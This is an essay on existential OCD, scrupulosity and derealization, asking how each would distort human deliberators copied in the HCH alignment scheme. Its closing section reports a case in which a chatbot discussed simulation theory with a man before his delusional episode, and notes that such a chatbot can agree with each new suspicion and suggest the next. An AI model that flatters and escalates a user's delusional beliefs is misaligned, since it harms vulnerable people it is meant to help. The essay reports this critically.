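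A need for certainty is probably part of the problem for many people with OCD, but it doesn't explain all of it. This need is particularly troublesome with existential questions, because a person can't check the answers the way they can check whether the stove is off.

### The philosopher who can't stop

A professor who has worked on free will for twenty years might think about it in the shower, at her son's football matches and at three in the morning, and say she can't stop when her husband asks her to. To decide whether this is an obsession, clinicians would want to know whether the thoughts are unwanted, whether she demands certainty, and whether the thinking interferes with her life.

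She chose the question and is proud of her work on it, whereas obsessive doubts typically feel alien to the person who has them. But she may welcome the question during the day and dread it at night. The fact that she finds the question reasonable doesn't prove much either. Halldorsson and Salkovskis point out that people with health anxiety consider their fears rational and so don't try to suppress them, yet eight of the ten in their study sought reassurance every day.

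It is just as hard to judge whether the questioning interferes with the professor's life, because thinking about such questions is her job. A bus driver who thought about free will for ten hours a day would get into trouble at work, but a professor can be promoted for it. A deliberator in HCH would be in the professor's position, since the work consists of thinking about the question, and a supervisor who saw someone doing it all day would notice nothing wrong.

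Her response to a good answer is more revealing. If she can write "probably", publish the paper and move on to a problem it raised, she has an unusually strong interest. If she rejects every answer because some doubt is still conceivable, and has been returning to the same objection since graduate school, she looks more like Steve than like Mill, whose answer to his own worry about free will lasted.

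Advocates of the inference-based approach, a rival theory of OCD, say that an obsessive doubt starts from an imagined possibility instead of evidence, and that the person then reasons backward until the danger feels real. *How my brain turned a tropical snack into an existential threat*, on icbt.online, gives the example of a fear of falling coconuts in Montreal in February. This test doesn't cleanly separate obsession from philosophy either, because philosophers learn to take remote possibilities seriously. A philosopher who asks whether an evil demon is deceiving her about everything also starts from a bare possibility, and does so on purpose. Unlike someone with an obsession, she can usually stop when the seminar ends, as Hume could when he played backgammon.

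If a professor can't stop thinking about free will and it makes her miserable, she has a good reason to see a therapist. That doesn't make her wrong about free will, and her papers may be excellent.

### Treating a fear that nobody can disprove

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face whatever sets off the obsession without performing the compulsion. For example, a patient might fear that she will vomit after touching a public door handle. In treatment, she touches door handles, doesn't wash, and finds that she doesn't vomit. The fear fades because what she feared repeatedly doesn't happen, a process psychologists call extinction.

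No such test exists for the meaning of life. In *Extinction and beyond*, Berg, Webler and colleagues (2024) describe how they treat another fear that can't be tested. Their example is a composite patient with scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of moral or religious failure. She believes that blasphemous thoughts will send her to hell unless she says a special prayer. The therapist describes her damnation to her in detail and records the description. After about five minutes, when she is very frightened, the therapist suggests that the thoughts may show how much she wants to avoid damnation, much as a vivid image of going over a cliff makes people step back from the edge. The therapist never tells her that there is no hell, because that would be reassurance. She listens to the recording at home twice a day without saying the prayer.

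Berg and colleagues think this treatment can work through habituation, a weaker reaction to something after repeated exposure, even though she won't learn from it whether she will go to hell. She may then find that she can bear not knowing.

Penzel's homework for existential obsessions is similar. Patients put up notes that say "Nothing is real", watch films like *Inception*, listen to short recordings of the feared idea, or write it out 25 times a day until it bores them. They agree with the thought when it comes, and they don't argue with it, analyze it, look up rebuttals or discuss it with anyone. His slogan is "If you want to think about it less, think about it more", by which he means facing the thought without trying to resolve it.

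The people who most need this may find it hardest. *I Doubt It Is Safe* (Morriss, Wake and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier evidence that people who have trouble tolerating uncertainty are also worse at learning that a threat has passed.

Penzel also asks patients to accept that their questions have no real answers. That is sensible advice for someone in Steve's state, but it's too strong as a claim about philosophy, as Mill's experience suggests. It is also awkward for a deliberator, whose job is to do what the treatment forbids. A patient who has recovered may be able to return to the question calmly and think well about it, or he may just have learned to leave it alone. Therapists' results can't settle which, because they measure distress and symptoms, not the quality of a patient's later views on death. *Phenomenological Considerations of the World of the Obsessive Patient* suggests that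 therapists draw on Kierkegaard's idea of a certainty that rests on commitment, not evidence. Such commitment might help Steve return to his programming, but nobody could use it to judge how likely he is to be right.

Research on existential obsessions is very limited. Abramowitz and colleagues give a conceptual account based on established models of OCD, and they call for assessment tools, tests of the proposed mechanisms and treatment trials. Penzel writes from clinical practice and doesn't report what became of Steve. Berg and colleagues say that their ideas still need testing. Exposure therapy has good support for OCD in general, so it is reasonable to try it for existential obsessions. But about half of the patients in the study by Ünver and colleagues had contamination obsessions, and the study had no category for existential ones. Simply Psychology's *Existential Concerns in OCD with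 Aggressive and Sexual Obsessions* summarizes a study that measured concerns about matters such as death and guilt, but a person can have these concerns without obsessing over them.

### Told to reach an answer

If only 2–3% of people have OCD, a deliberator picked at random very likely won't have it, and an instruction to reach an answer will probably do him no harm. But suppose the deliberator is Steve, who has existential OCD. He has a day to do his best to decide whether anything people do matters if humanity eventually dies out. According to the psychiatric hospital Sheppard Pratt, people with existential OCD are already convinced that they need to figure such questions out. Steve's task now actually requires him to try, and nobody will tell him to stop going over the arguments, because that is what he was assigned to do.

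The wording of the instruction could make a difference. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* describes experiments in which MacDonald and Davey had healthy volunteers correct a text full of errors. Among volunteers in a bad mood, those who asked themselves "Did I do as much as I can?" checked more than those who asked whether they felt like continuing. One explanation is that people take a bad mood as a sign that they haven't done enough if that is what they are asking, but as a sign that they should quit if they are asking whether they feel like going on. Critics object that the effect appeared only in complex tasks, which makes it harder to use as an explanation of why people keep checking a tap. The objection may matter less for Steve, because the question he has to answer is complex.

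"Do your best to reach an answer" closely resembles the first of those questions, so it might keep Steve going until the deadline, when he would write something too hedged to be useful. A safer instruction would be to work for two hours and then write down the best answer so far, how likely it is to be right, and what is still open. That limits the rechecking and makes "I don't know, perhaps 60%" an acceptable result. It may not be enough for someone who needs certainty, who could spend the two hours worrying about whether 60% should be 65%.

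HCH would also give Steve assistants to ask, all of them copies of himself. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten OCD patients, and seven connected reassurance with getting rid of responsibility. Passing a question down the tree is an easy way to do that. Steve could put the same doubt to ten copies in slightly different words and study their answers for signs of hesitation. He might not even get the usual few minutes of relief, because he would only be reassuring himself. All ten patients had tried that, and they found it less effective than hearing reassurance from somebody else.

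## How do moral demands and enormous stakes turn into scrupulosity?

Unlike Steve, who can't settle whether anything matters, someone with scrupulosity is sure that something matters enormously but can't settle whether they have already failed at it. One example is the patient who feared that blasphemous thoughts would send her to hell. Clinicians mostly consider scrupulosity a form of OCD, and the DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use, doesn't list it as a separate diagnosis. Laura Crosskey, a clinical psychologist who treats it, says in the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Is It Possible to Be Too Good?* that she has also seen it in people with schizophrenia.

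The religious form of scrupulosity is better known. In a first-person account in Christianity Today (2025), the writer describes reading the Bible for hours a day, repeatedly praying the same verse, and confessing sins that may never have happened, "just in case". The writer contrasts this with legalism, an excessive concern with religious rules. A legalist may feel much better after talking with the pastor, but the scrupulous person's fear comes back, as it does for other people with OCD who seek reassurance.

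Jesse Summers and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, philosophers at Duke University, describe religious and secular cases in their book *Clean Hands?* (2019). Birondo (2020) quotes two of them in a review also titled *Clean Hands?*. One patient fears that supermarket cashiers have undercharged him, so he takes his receipts home, checks them item by item, and keeps some for months in the hope that the urge will fade. Another finds museums agonizing because she thinks every painted person is a graven image. To please her parents, she pretends to look at the paintings but looks at the frames instead. On the podcast, Sinnott-Armstrong adds the case of a man who stays at home in case he says something racist and corrupts whoever hears it.

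The usual questionnaire, the revised Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity, has 15 statements that people rate from 0 ("never") to 4, so the highest possible total is 60. As *The Effect of Trait and State Disgust on Fear of God and Sin* explains, ten statements concern fear of sin, such as "I am afraid of having immoral thoughts", and five concern fear of God, such as "I worry that God is upset with me". Ghayas, Noureen and Lewis (2024), in *Urdu Translation and Validation of the Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity-Revised*, found the same two groups of statements among 443 Muslim students, so the inventory isn't only for Christians. However, it doesn't suit nonbelievers. Even a severely ill atheist who checks his receipts ten times a night would presumably score zero on the five statements about God, which would limit his total to 40.

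### When a thought counts as a deed

People with scrupulosity often treat a thought as if it were an action, which psychologists call thought-action fusion. *Explanation of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder and Major Depressive Disorder* describes two forms. In the moral form, a person believes that thinking of something bad is as wrong as doing it. Summers's example on the podcast is imagining that he bumps into someone and feeling as guilty as if he had. In the likelihood form, a person believes that thinking of an event makes it more likely. His example is imagining that someone stumbles on their way out and then fearing that they will.

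Not everyone with OCD thinks this way. In *Autism and Schizotypal Traits in Relation to Thought-Action Fusion in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, 83 patients averaged 19.3 out of 48 on moral thought-action fusion, with a standard deviation of 11.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one patient in six scored below 8. *Obsessive Beliefs in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that people with depression, eating disorders and social anxiety can have these beliefs too.

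A deliberator with thought-action fusion would struggle with questions about catastrophe. Suppose a copy of Hugh has to work out how an engineered virus might kill everyone, so that somebody can prevent it. The moral form may make him feel like a murderer for imagining it in detail, so he leaves the detail out. The likelihood form is harder to dismiss because in HCH it is partly true. What Hugh writes may influence what a powerful AI does, so he can't reassure himself that ideas never hurt anyone. He would have to remember that only the written answer has influence, and that leaving something out of it can also do harm.

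### Multiplying by infinity

Crosskey points out that people who fear dirty hands may be afraid of dying, while people with scrupulosity may be afraid of doing their soul "infinite harm". This difference matters a lot to someone who reasons by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

If you have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000, the expected loss is $10, so it makes sense to spend a few minutes checking. If the check lowers the chance to one in a million, the expected loss falls to one cent and there is no point in checking again. But if the possible loss is infinite, such as eternal damnation, the expected loss is infinite at any probability above zero. Evidence could make damnation a billion times less likely without reducing the expected loss, and evidence almost never justifies a probability of exactly zero.

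If damnation is an infinite loss, any chance of it carries an infinite expected loss, which explains why only certainty would bring relief. But this doesn't justify compulsive prayer. If one more prayer lowers the chance of damnation without eliminating it, the expected loss is infinite with or without the prayer, so comparing expected losses gives no reason to pray again. The scrupulous person needs a further rule, such as "always choose the lower chance of an infinite loss". That rule is very plausible but harsh, because it makes any finite sacrifice worthwhile if it reduces the chance at all. If each prayer does reduce it, a person who follows the rule should pray until he collapses.

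The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used infinity to argue for religion. Reason can't decide whether God exists, he said, so we have to bet. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose only some worldly pleasures. Any chance above zero that God exists therefore makes belief the better bet. Pascal advised people who can't believe at will to act like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows. A scrupulous reader who took this advice could ask after every mass whether he had meant it.

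A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe in order to win a bet. Belief then carries some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss, so its expected value is undefined. A calm philosopher can reasonably set the wager aside for this reason, but a frightened person may start to fear punishment from several gods instead of one.

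### Pascal meets a mugger

The trouble can arise even with finite stakes. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky first described the problem in a blog post, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical but finite number of people unless he gets some money. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a dialogue in which a mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum later. Pascal doubts that the mugger will pay, and thinks a bigger promise is even less likely to be kept. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. His final offer is 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life, according to Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), which continues the story.

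Say Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion. The expected gain is then 1,000 happy days, which is worth much more than his wallet. Pascal can lower the chance further, but the mugger can easily name a bigger number. Pascal is safe only if his trust falls faster than the promises grow, so that he considers a promise a thousand times as large more than a thousand times less likely. There's no obvious reason why a reasonable person's trust would always fall that fast.

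*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging without magic. The mugger is in a pub and wants a pint, and he appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it. If, to use invented numbers, 10^30 people could live in the future and buying the pint has a one in 10^20 chance of determining whether they do, buying it saves ten billion lives in expectation. By the same reasoning, not buying it might save as many. Every email and bus journey also has some minute chance of changing the future, so a person who takes this reasoning seriously faces a moral question with billions of lives at stake each time, and can worry about these questions all day as a religious person might worry about their soul.

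Enormous stakes take away the usual excuse to stop worrying, which is that the risk is too small to bother with. They probably don't start scrupulosity, though, since the man with the receipts worries about the price of groceries.

### What it costs to refuse

Philosophers have tried hard to find a principled way to turn the mugger down, but Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way has a serious drawback. To illustrate the problem, suppose you are certain to get one more happy year, and someone offers you a 99% chance of 1,000 years instead, which sounds better. The next trade gives you a 98% chance of a million years. Each trade multiplies your chance by 0.99 and the years by 1,000. After 1,000 trades, your chance is about 1 in 23,000, and the prize is a number of years with 3,001 digits.

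If you accept every trade and agree that the last ticket is better than the first, your view is "reckless", because with enough trades you would give up a guaranteed good for an arbitrarily small chance of a vastly bigger one. If you refuse at some point, your view is "timid", because you turn down a vastly bigger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to accept each trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Then A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis illustrates excessive timidity with the example of running out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shop.

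One popular reply to the mugger is that value has an upper limit. If no life or future can be worth more than 100 units, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of anything is worth practically nothing. A lower limit likewise rules out infinite losses. But if the world is already so good that its value is 99.99, even a future a trillion times as large could add at most 0.01, so it wouldn't be worth an extra 1-in-5,000 risk of losing everything. With a lower limit, a terrible enough catastrophe hardly gets worse if it kills a billion more people. Many people who like the limit because it answers the mugger will find that hard to accept.

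Another reply is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This protects people from Pascal's mugging, according to the *Summary* of a working paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen. But it is hard to decide where to put the threshold and what to apply it to. If the threshold is one in a million, then 10,000 copies of Hugh could each ignore a risk of one in two million, and together ignore a risk of about 1 in 200. Anyone can also split a likely disaster into unlikely versions, by specifying the day, the place and the weather, until each falls below the threshold.

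Jewish law has a threshold for acceptable risk, but it isn't a number. *Clean Hands*, another review of the book, published in First Things, begins with Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, who had to decide whether a man may play ball for a living when he could get seriously hurt. Feinstein said yes, because people needn't avoid a risk that is a normal and reasonable part of earning a living. He cited a Talmudic precedent about fruit pickers who climb to high branches. This standard is probably more useful to an anxious person than a number, because the community has already decided which risks are acceptable.

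None of these replies would reliably calm a person who wants certainty. He can always think there is a 1% chance that value has no limit, and 1% of infinity is still infinite. He can also worry about whether multiplying is the right way to combine moral theories, which is an open question. In Russell's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. This is sensible, but a scrupulous person may already be quick to suspect a mistake.

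### Are scrupulous judgments moral judgments?

Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that judgments made in a state of scrupulosity are distorted, and that the worst of them aren't really moral judgments. If so, designers have reason to distrust such judgments even when they sound principled.

They first claim that anxiety, rather than concern for other people, explains what the scrupulous person does. Their example is Big John, who greets everyone he passes in a large office building and arrives late for work. In Summers's telling, John feels anxious and looks for a reason. He decides that he has failed to love his neighbors as himself, says hello to everybody, and feels better. He then takes the relief as evidence that he was right about the cause. But anxiety tends to fade anyway, and he might also have felt better after doing something unrelated, such as watering the office plants.

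This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from case histories. In *Clean Hands*, a largely admiring review, Radden notes that most of the cases are little more than a paragraph long and that they come from people who sought or received help. She also wanted to hear more about how the anxiety feels. Without that, it is hard to be sure whether John greets people to soothe himself or because he cares about them, and he may well do both.

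According to Huang's review in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, *Clean Hands?* claims that anxiety pulls attention toward whatever would justify or relieve it. The book uses this to explain why scrupulous people fix on a narrow part of morality, struggle to turn to more important matters, and treat ideals as minimum requirements. Radden adds that they attend to possible harms instead of likely ones.

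Kurth, in *Moral Anxiety*, gives a reason to doubt that anxiety generally does this. He argues that the unease people feel before a new or difficult moral decision helps them see that the decision is important and prompts them to reflect and gather information. The two views are compatible, since Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong limit their claim to anxiety in people with OCD. Unease is useful if the information can end it, but information can't end John's because there will be new people in the corridor tomorrow.

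Finally, they claim that a moral judgment has to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation. In the most corrupted cases, a judgment that responds to the judge's need for relief is "no longer a moral judgment at all".

A judgment can be correct without being genuine. A doctor who double-checks a dose only because she fears a lawsuit is still right that the wrong dose would hurt the patient. Summers accepts this on the podcast, saying that scrupulosity could lead someone to do all the right things, though it would be "kind of a coincidence". Sinnott-Armstrong says he doesn't know whether scrupulous people believe their extreme moral claims at the deepest level.

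Whether a judgment is genuine matters when deciding how much to praise Big John, but only its accuracy matters for HCH. The argument gives reason to doubt that accuracy, though nobody in these discussions compares scrupulous people's answers with those of others. Summers also thinks that scrupulous people are often right about the risks, and that the disorder lies in how they react. A scrupulous copy of Hugh might therefore estimate correctly that a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone, and then recommend abandoning the plan.

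### Guilt among effective altruists

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that two features of morality make people vulnerable to scrupulosity. Its demands are absolute, so inconvenience is no excuse, and some of them are unlimited, so a person could always have given a little more. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for how to do the most good, makes this lack of a limit hard to overlook.

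*Appendix A*, which accompanies a post on "impact obsession", reports that many effective altruists, including the writers in the past, believed they should do only as much self-care as necessary. The writers think this belief can lead vulnerable people to dismiss the damage from overwork, and they see it as closely related to scrupulosity. In *Whatever Is Not Best Is Forbidden*, a blogger who had heard stories about anxious friends in the movement compares them to a Catholic who receives absolution and gets straight back in line, worried that she made a mistake in her confession. The blogger calls the comparison speculative.

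*Moral-Epistemic Scrupulosity* describes a related problem, a compulsion to think correctly. Its writer spent years looking for a method that would guarantee safety from error, in Sufi treatises, Western philosophy, Buddhist meditation halls and rationalist forums. Because the compulsion appeared in such different settings, the writer's temperament may explain more of it than any one doctrine does. These are first-person accounts by people who had a reason to write, so they can't show how common such guilt is, or whether effective altruism causes it or attracts people who already have it.

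### Illness or consistency?

Suppose Nadia believes that she ought to give money away until giving more would hurt her as much as it would help someone else. She gives away $100 a day, lives in one small room, and feels guilty when she buys coffee. She may be ill, or she may just be acting on her principles more consistently than most people act on theirs.

The size of Nadia's donations doesn't settle whether she is ill. Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong say that religious extremists aren't mentally ill merely because they are extreme, although Birondo complains that they never explain why Martin Luther and Ignatius of Loyola, who both showed strong signs of scrupulosity, count as devout and not ill. Radden has a similar worry about the Jains, whose strict religious practices the book treats as not pathological but says little about. Nadia's guilt doesn't settle the question either, because if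 her theory is true, she really has fallen short.

A better test is whether Nadia can act on reasons that her own theory recognizes. Suppose a friend shows her that if she slept properly and replaced her broken laptop, she would earn more and give away more over the next ten years. If she is consistent, she buys the laptop, but if she is scrupulous, she may agree with every step and still be unable to buy it because spending the money feels unbearable. Sinnott-Armstrong's imaginary donor is a more extreme case. He gives so much that his family has to live in a car, loses his job, and then doesn't have $100 to give. Crosskey has treated real people with this problem, who were so afraid of doing wrong at work that they ended up praying and crying under their desks.

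Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong use a similar idea to justify treatment. They argue that the patient neglects things he considers important, so a therapist can point this out without imposing her own morality. Huang objects that many people have conflicting moral beliefs and nobody thinks they need treatment, so the justification must really rest on pathological anxiety. Huang's objection seems right. Nadia counts as ill because dread stops her from acting on reasons she accepts, and this seriously harms her life. If she is calm, healthy and willing to change her mind, she isn't ill, and anyone who thinks she gives too much has to find something wrong with her theory.

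An examiner could give Hugh the same test before anyone copies him. The examiner would ask him a moral question, tell him a fact that by his own principles should change his answer, and see whether he changes it.

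## Can doubting that the world is real make it feel unreal?

Hugh could pass that test and still have a different problem. Suppose he spends a day thinking about whether the world is a computer simulation, and by late afternoon his desk looks like a stage prop and his own voice seems to belong to someone else. The desk feels fake to him even though he doesn't believe it is.

Derealization is the feeling that one's surroundings are unreal, and depersonalization is the feeling of being detached from oneself. *Depersonalization/Derealization Disorder*, Spiegel's entry in the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors, describes people who feel like robots or like outside observers of their own lives. Some feel emotionally numb. The world may seem colorless or dreamlike, as if behind a glass wall, and time may seem to pass too slowly or too fast.

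Between 25% and 75% of people have had such a feeling at least once, but only 1–2% ever have the disorder. A diagnosis requires that the feelings persist or recur, and that they cause serious distress or interfere with work or social life. The disorder starts at 16 on average. Only 5% of cases start after 25, and it rarely begins after 40. If Hugh is middle-aged and has never had it, he is therefore unlikely to develop it in ordinary life, though this may not apply to a whole day of deliberate doubt.

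Many patients have been through severe stress, such as emotional abuse in childhood or the unexpected death of someone close. Episodes can follow anxiety, depression, trouble at work or with money, or the use of marijuana, ketamine or hallucinogens. Spiegel doesn't list philosophy as a trigger, which is mild evidence that it isn't a common one, although a doctor who hears about both a stressful event and philosophical study will probably record only the stressful event.

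### Believing it, feeling it and being deluded

A philosopher may think there is a 20% chance that we live in a simulation without her kitchen feeling any less real. A teenager with derealization may feel that his kitchen is a film set while knowing that it's a kitchen. According to Spiegel, people with the disorder always know that the unreality is only a feeling, which is how doctors distinguish it from psychosis. A man with a delusion is convinced that the kitchen is fake, and nobody can persuade him otherwise.

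The philosopher and the deluded man could use the same words about their kitchens, but she can give her reasons and would lower her 20% estimate if somebody found a mistake in them. Penzel treats unwanted doubts about reality, which differ from both the philosopher's view and the man's delusion.

Things can also feel real to people who know they aren't. *Ethical Challenges of Using Virtual Environments* describes people whose heart rate goes up when they stand at the edge of a deep pit in virtual reality, although they needn't believe the pit is there. The philosopher Alexandre Billon uses the term "sense of existence" for the awareness that normally leads us to judge that something is real. In *The Sense of Existence* (2022), he gives the example of a person who took a hallucinogen ten minutes ago and sees a monster in Loch Ness. The person may have this sense but rightly judge, because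 of the drug, that there is no monster.

The feeling of unreality probably isn't enough to produce a delusion. People with Cotard delusion claim that they or the things around them don't exist. Billon (2024) explains in *The psychopathology of metaphysics* that researchers usually regard this as the delusional version of depersonalization, in which people have similar experiences but take them at face value. According to the most widespread theories, such delusions arise from these experiences combined with an unusually severe bias in thinking. So if the world feels unreal to a copy of Hugh, he won't necessarily insist that it is.

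### Which comes first?

Stress or a drug may make the world feel unreal, and the person then looks for an explanation. "I'm in a simulation" describes the feeling rather well, so he starts to doubt that the world is real. The doubt may instead come first, and either bring on the feeling or keep it going when it would otherwise have faded.

Some old case histories support the first account. In 1883 the French doctor Benjamin Ball described a patient who couldn't stop doubting that he and the things around him existed. Objects kept their usual shapes and colors, yet the whole world seemed to him "like a gigantic hallucination". Ball called him a "metaphysician doubter", and other doctors soon found similar patients. Billon says that many psychologists of the time had doctorates in philosophy and that they checked whether these patients had picked up their ideas from books. One of them, Hesnard,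 wrote in 1909 that he had looked carefully for such influences in all his patients and never found any. These are clinical impressions from more than a century ago, but if Hesnard was right, reading philosophers like Descartes didn't cause his patients' symptoms.

The science writer John Horgan recounts in Scientific American's *When Things Feel Unreal, Is That a Delusion or an Insight?* that a drug trip in 1981 left him convinced that existence is the fever dream of an insane god. For months the world seemed flimsy, like a screen with images on it, and he was afraid that everything might vanish. The feelings weakened over the years, but the ideas stayed with him. The drug may well have caused both the idea and the feeling, so it would be hard to say that either caused the other. His former student Camille has had feelings of unreality since childhood, presumably well before she came across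 any arguments that the world is unreal.

None of this rules out the second account. Billon quotes a blogger with derealization who says that most people find the simulation hypothesis fun, but that for people with derealization it's "a question that we have to constantly tell ourselves not to pursue". The blogger seems to have found that thinking about it makes things worse. Perhaps a bad night or a panic attack usually starts the feeling of unreality, and the doubt then gives the person a reason to keep examining that feeling.

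### How alarm keeps the feeling going

*Depersonalisation disorder (2003)*, by Hunter and colleagues, proposes a psychological model of the disorder that explains how doubting that the world is real could make it feel unreal. The paper places these experiences on a continuum from brief episodes in healthy people to a chronic illness, which it links with anxiety disorders.

Suppose Hugh has slept badly, and at three in the afternoon his hands look as if they belong to someone else. If he thinks "I'm tired", he goes back to work, and the feeling fades once he has rested. But if he thinks "I'm going mad" or "I've damaged my brain", he becomes anxious, which makes the feeling stronger. He starts checking whether it is still there. He looks at his hands again, touches the desk, and asks himself whether it feels as real as it did that morning. Checking keeps his attention on the feeling, and each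 time he finds it he has another reason to be afraid. Panic attacks can grow in a similar way, when someone takes a racing heart for the start of a heart attack.

Hunter and colleagues later tested part of this model. They gave people one minute to think of as many reasons as possible for such symptoms, and patients with the disorder were less likely than healthy people to give harmless, everyday ones. This fits the model, but we would also expect it if the illness came first. Someone who has felt unreal for five years, even on holiday and after sleeping well, has learned that tiredness doesn't explain it.

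Under this model, the risk arises when the world already feels unreal to Hugh for an ordinary reason, and the philosophical question he is working on suggests an alarming explanation. He may also think that checking whether things seem real is part of his job. When he is calm, he can spend the day on simulation arguments without ever looking at his hands to check whether they seem real.

Treatment mostly directs attention elsewhere. Therapists may help patients interrupt obsessive thoughts about unreality, give them absorbing tasks, or have them hold a piece of ice or play loud music. According to Spiegel, even people with lasting symptoms may function almost normally if they keep their minds busy with other things. Camille says it helps to let the feelings flow rather than fight them, which also fits the model. In HCH, working out how much energy space travel needs is useful for derealization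 in a way that deciding whether the world is real isn't, so designers might do well to let a copy hand back the second question and take another.

### What the patients may have lost

Horgan wonders whether derealization inspired some famous theories, such as Plato's comparison of the things we see to shadows on a cave wall, or Bostrom's suggestion that we probably live in a simulation. Billon argues that the patients are evidence against such theories.

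The theories he has in mind start from the idea that we can know only the structure of the world. Physicists define an electron's charge by how the electron interacts with other things, and its mass by how it resists acceleration. These definitions describe what an electron does, but not what it is apart from that. Perception seems to have the same limit, because seeing that an apple is green tells us only how it looks to us. If structure is all we can know, our world is, for all we know, no different from a very detailed simulation with the same structure.

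Billon replies that people with depersonalization have lost the impression that something substantial underlies what they perceive. Billon argues that they can't have lost structure, because researchers have tested their senses and movements and found them normal. Patients see the same shapes, colors and distances as before, and they catch a ball or cross a road as well as anyone, so they must still perceive what things do. One patient, after an attack had passed, spoke of being reminded that there was "a real substrate" to what had seemed a dream. The rest of us have this impression all the time and so never notice it, which would explain why philosophers think we learn nothing from experience about what things are.

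The test results are the strongest part of this argument, because patients find the feeling very hard to describe and may be speaking in metaphors, as Billon admits. But the patients could have lost something else, or gained something. Dub, another philosopher, thinks they have an extra emotion of unreality.

Even if Billon is right about what healthy people experience, the experience could be misleading. We have a strong impression that the ground is still, and anyone who suddenly lost that impression would be terrified, but the Earth is moving. The philosopher David Chalmers takes roughly this position. He accepts that the world seems to have the kind of reality Billon describes, but says modern science has discredited this impression and argues that a purely structural world, even a virtual one, is real enough. Billon objects that patients would then see the world more accurately than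 healthy people do. That would be odd, but losing a false impression could make someone both more accurate and much less able to cope.

Even without settling this, we can see how a copy of Hugh could go wrong. If he decides at four o'clock that the world is a simulation because his desk looks fake, he has treated a symptom as an argument. The point about electrons would be just as good a reason on a day when the desk looked fine. The copy above him should ask which of the two led him to his conclusion.

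### Half an hour in a headset

To test whether doubting that the world is real makes it feel unreal, researchers could randomly assign half of a group to spend a day on arguments that the world is a simulation and the other half to spend it on another topic, such as the foundations of arithmetic. Everyone would report any feelings of unreality before, just after and a week later. Experiments with virtual reality have a similar design, but they show people a convincing artificial world instead of giving them a reason to doubt the real one.

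Dolan (2022), in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*, describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 80 healthy people to play the fantasy game Skyrim for half an hour, either with a headset or on an ordinary screen. Participants filled in a questionnaire on depersonalization just before and just after playing, then a day and a week later. Scores tended to rise in both groups immediately after the game, and rose more with the headset. The symptoms stayed below the level that would concern a clinician, and the effect was gone by the next day.

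Other evidence suggests that the effect is brief. In *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming*, several participants new to the technology described mild to moderate feelings of dissociation, a broader term that includes depersonalization and derealization. These feelings usually faded after an hour or two. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann, in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, surveyed 754 users and found no linear relationship between symptoms and time spent in virtual reality over the past six months. This is reassuring, although people who felt bad after using a headset may have used it less. VR Room (2022) also points out that a half-hour session doesn't show what happens to someone who plays for eight hours a day.

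De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli (2026) also measured thinking in a newer experiment, reported in *Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness*. Students played the game Half-Life: Alyx for 35 minutes on a screen, with a headset, or with a headset on a treadmill that let them walk through the game. Both headset groups scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the screen group on "positive depersonalization", a pleasant form of detachment from oneself. If scores follow a bell curve, the average headset player felt more of it than almost four-fifths of the screen players. A similar difference in derealization was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of scales tested.

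Afterwards the students named the colors of printed words that spelled out other colors, and listed unusual uses for things like a paperclip. De Pisapia and colleagues found no broad change in performance. But with 24 people per group, they could reliably detect only differences that explained at least about 12% of the variation in scores, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Thirteen of the 37 people assigned to the headset without a treadmill dropped out, mostly because they felt sick, compared with one of 25 in the screen group. Those who remained in the headset group may have been unusually hardy.

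Virtual reality may produce these feelings for reasons that have little to do with doubt. The review *Adverse Effects of Virtual and Augmented Reality Interventions in Psychiatry* says that nobody fully understands the mechanism, and that the main hypotheses involve a conflict between the senses. The player's eyes see movement while the balance organs in the inner ear detect none, which doesn't happen when someone considers an argument about simulations. The small rise among people who played on a screen is perhaps more relevant, since they had no headset to confuse their sense of balance. It may have occurred because they were absorbed in another world for half an hour, or because a list of questions about feeling unreal makes people look for the feeling.

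These experiments show that a healthy person can feel slightly unreal for a short time and recover without treatment. They also provide a little evidence that such a person can still do simple mental tasks. Studies of patients also suggest this. According to Billon, the attention problems they have found are very subtle.

Naming colors is very different from judging what humanity should do, though. A copy who feels numb, and to whom other people seem lifeless, might reason flawlessly about energy but give too little weight to suffering. Horgan raises a similar worry when he asks why anyone would care about poverty or war in a video game. But he also says that derealization made him see other people more clearly and care about them more, or at least that this is what he tells himself. The feeling may not push every deliberator's moral judgment in the same direction.

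### A man, a chatbot and a simulation

In 2025 The New York Times reported on a man who discussed simulation theory with a chatbot and then had a delusional episode. The philosophical idea came up before his illness became obvious, the reverse of the order in Hesnard's patients.

One case can show that this sequence occurs, but not that the conversations caused the episode. Someone who is starting to lose touch with reality may be drawn to the idea that the world is fake and want to talk about it for hours. It is also hard to separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the chatbot, which, unlike a book about simulation theory, can agree with each new suspicion and suggest the next.

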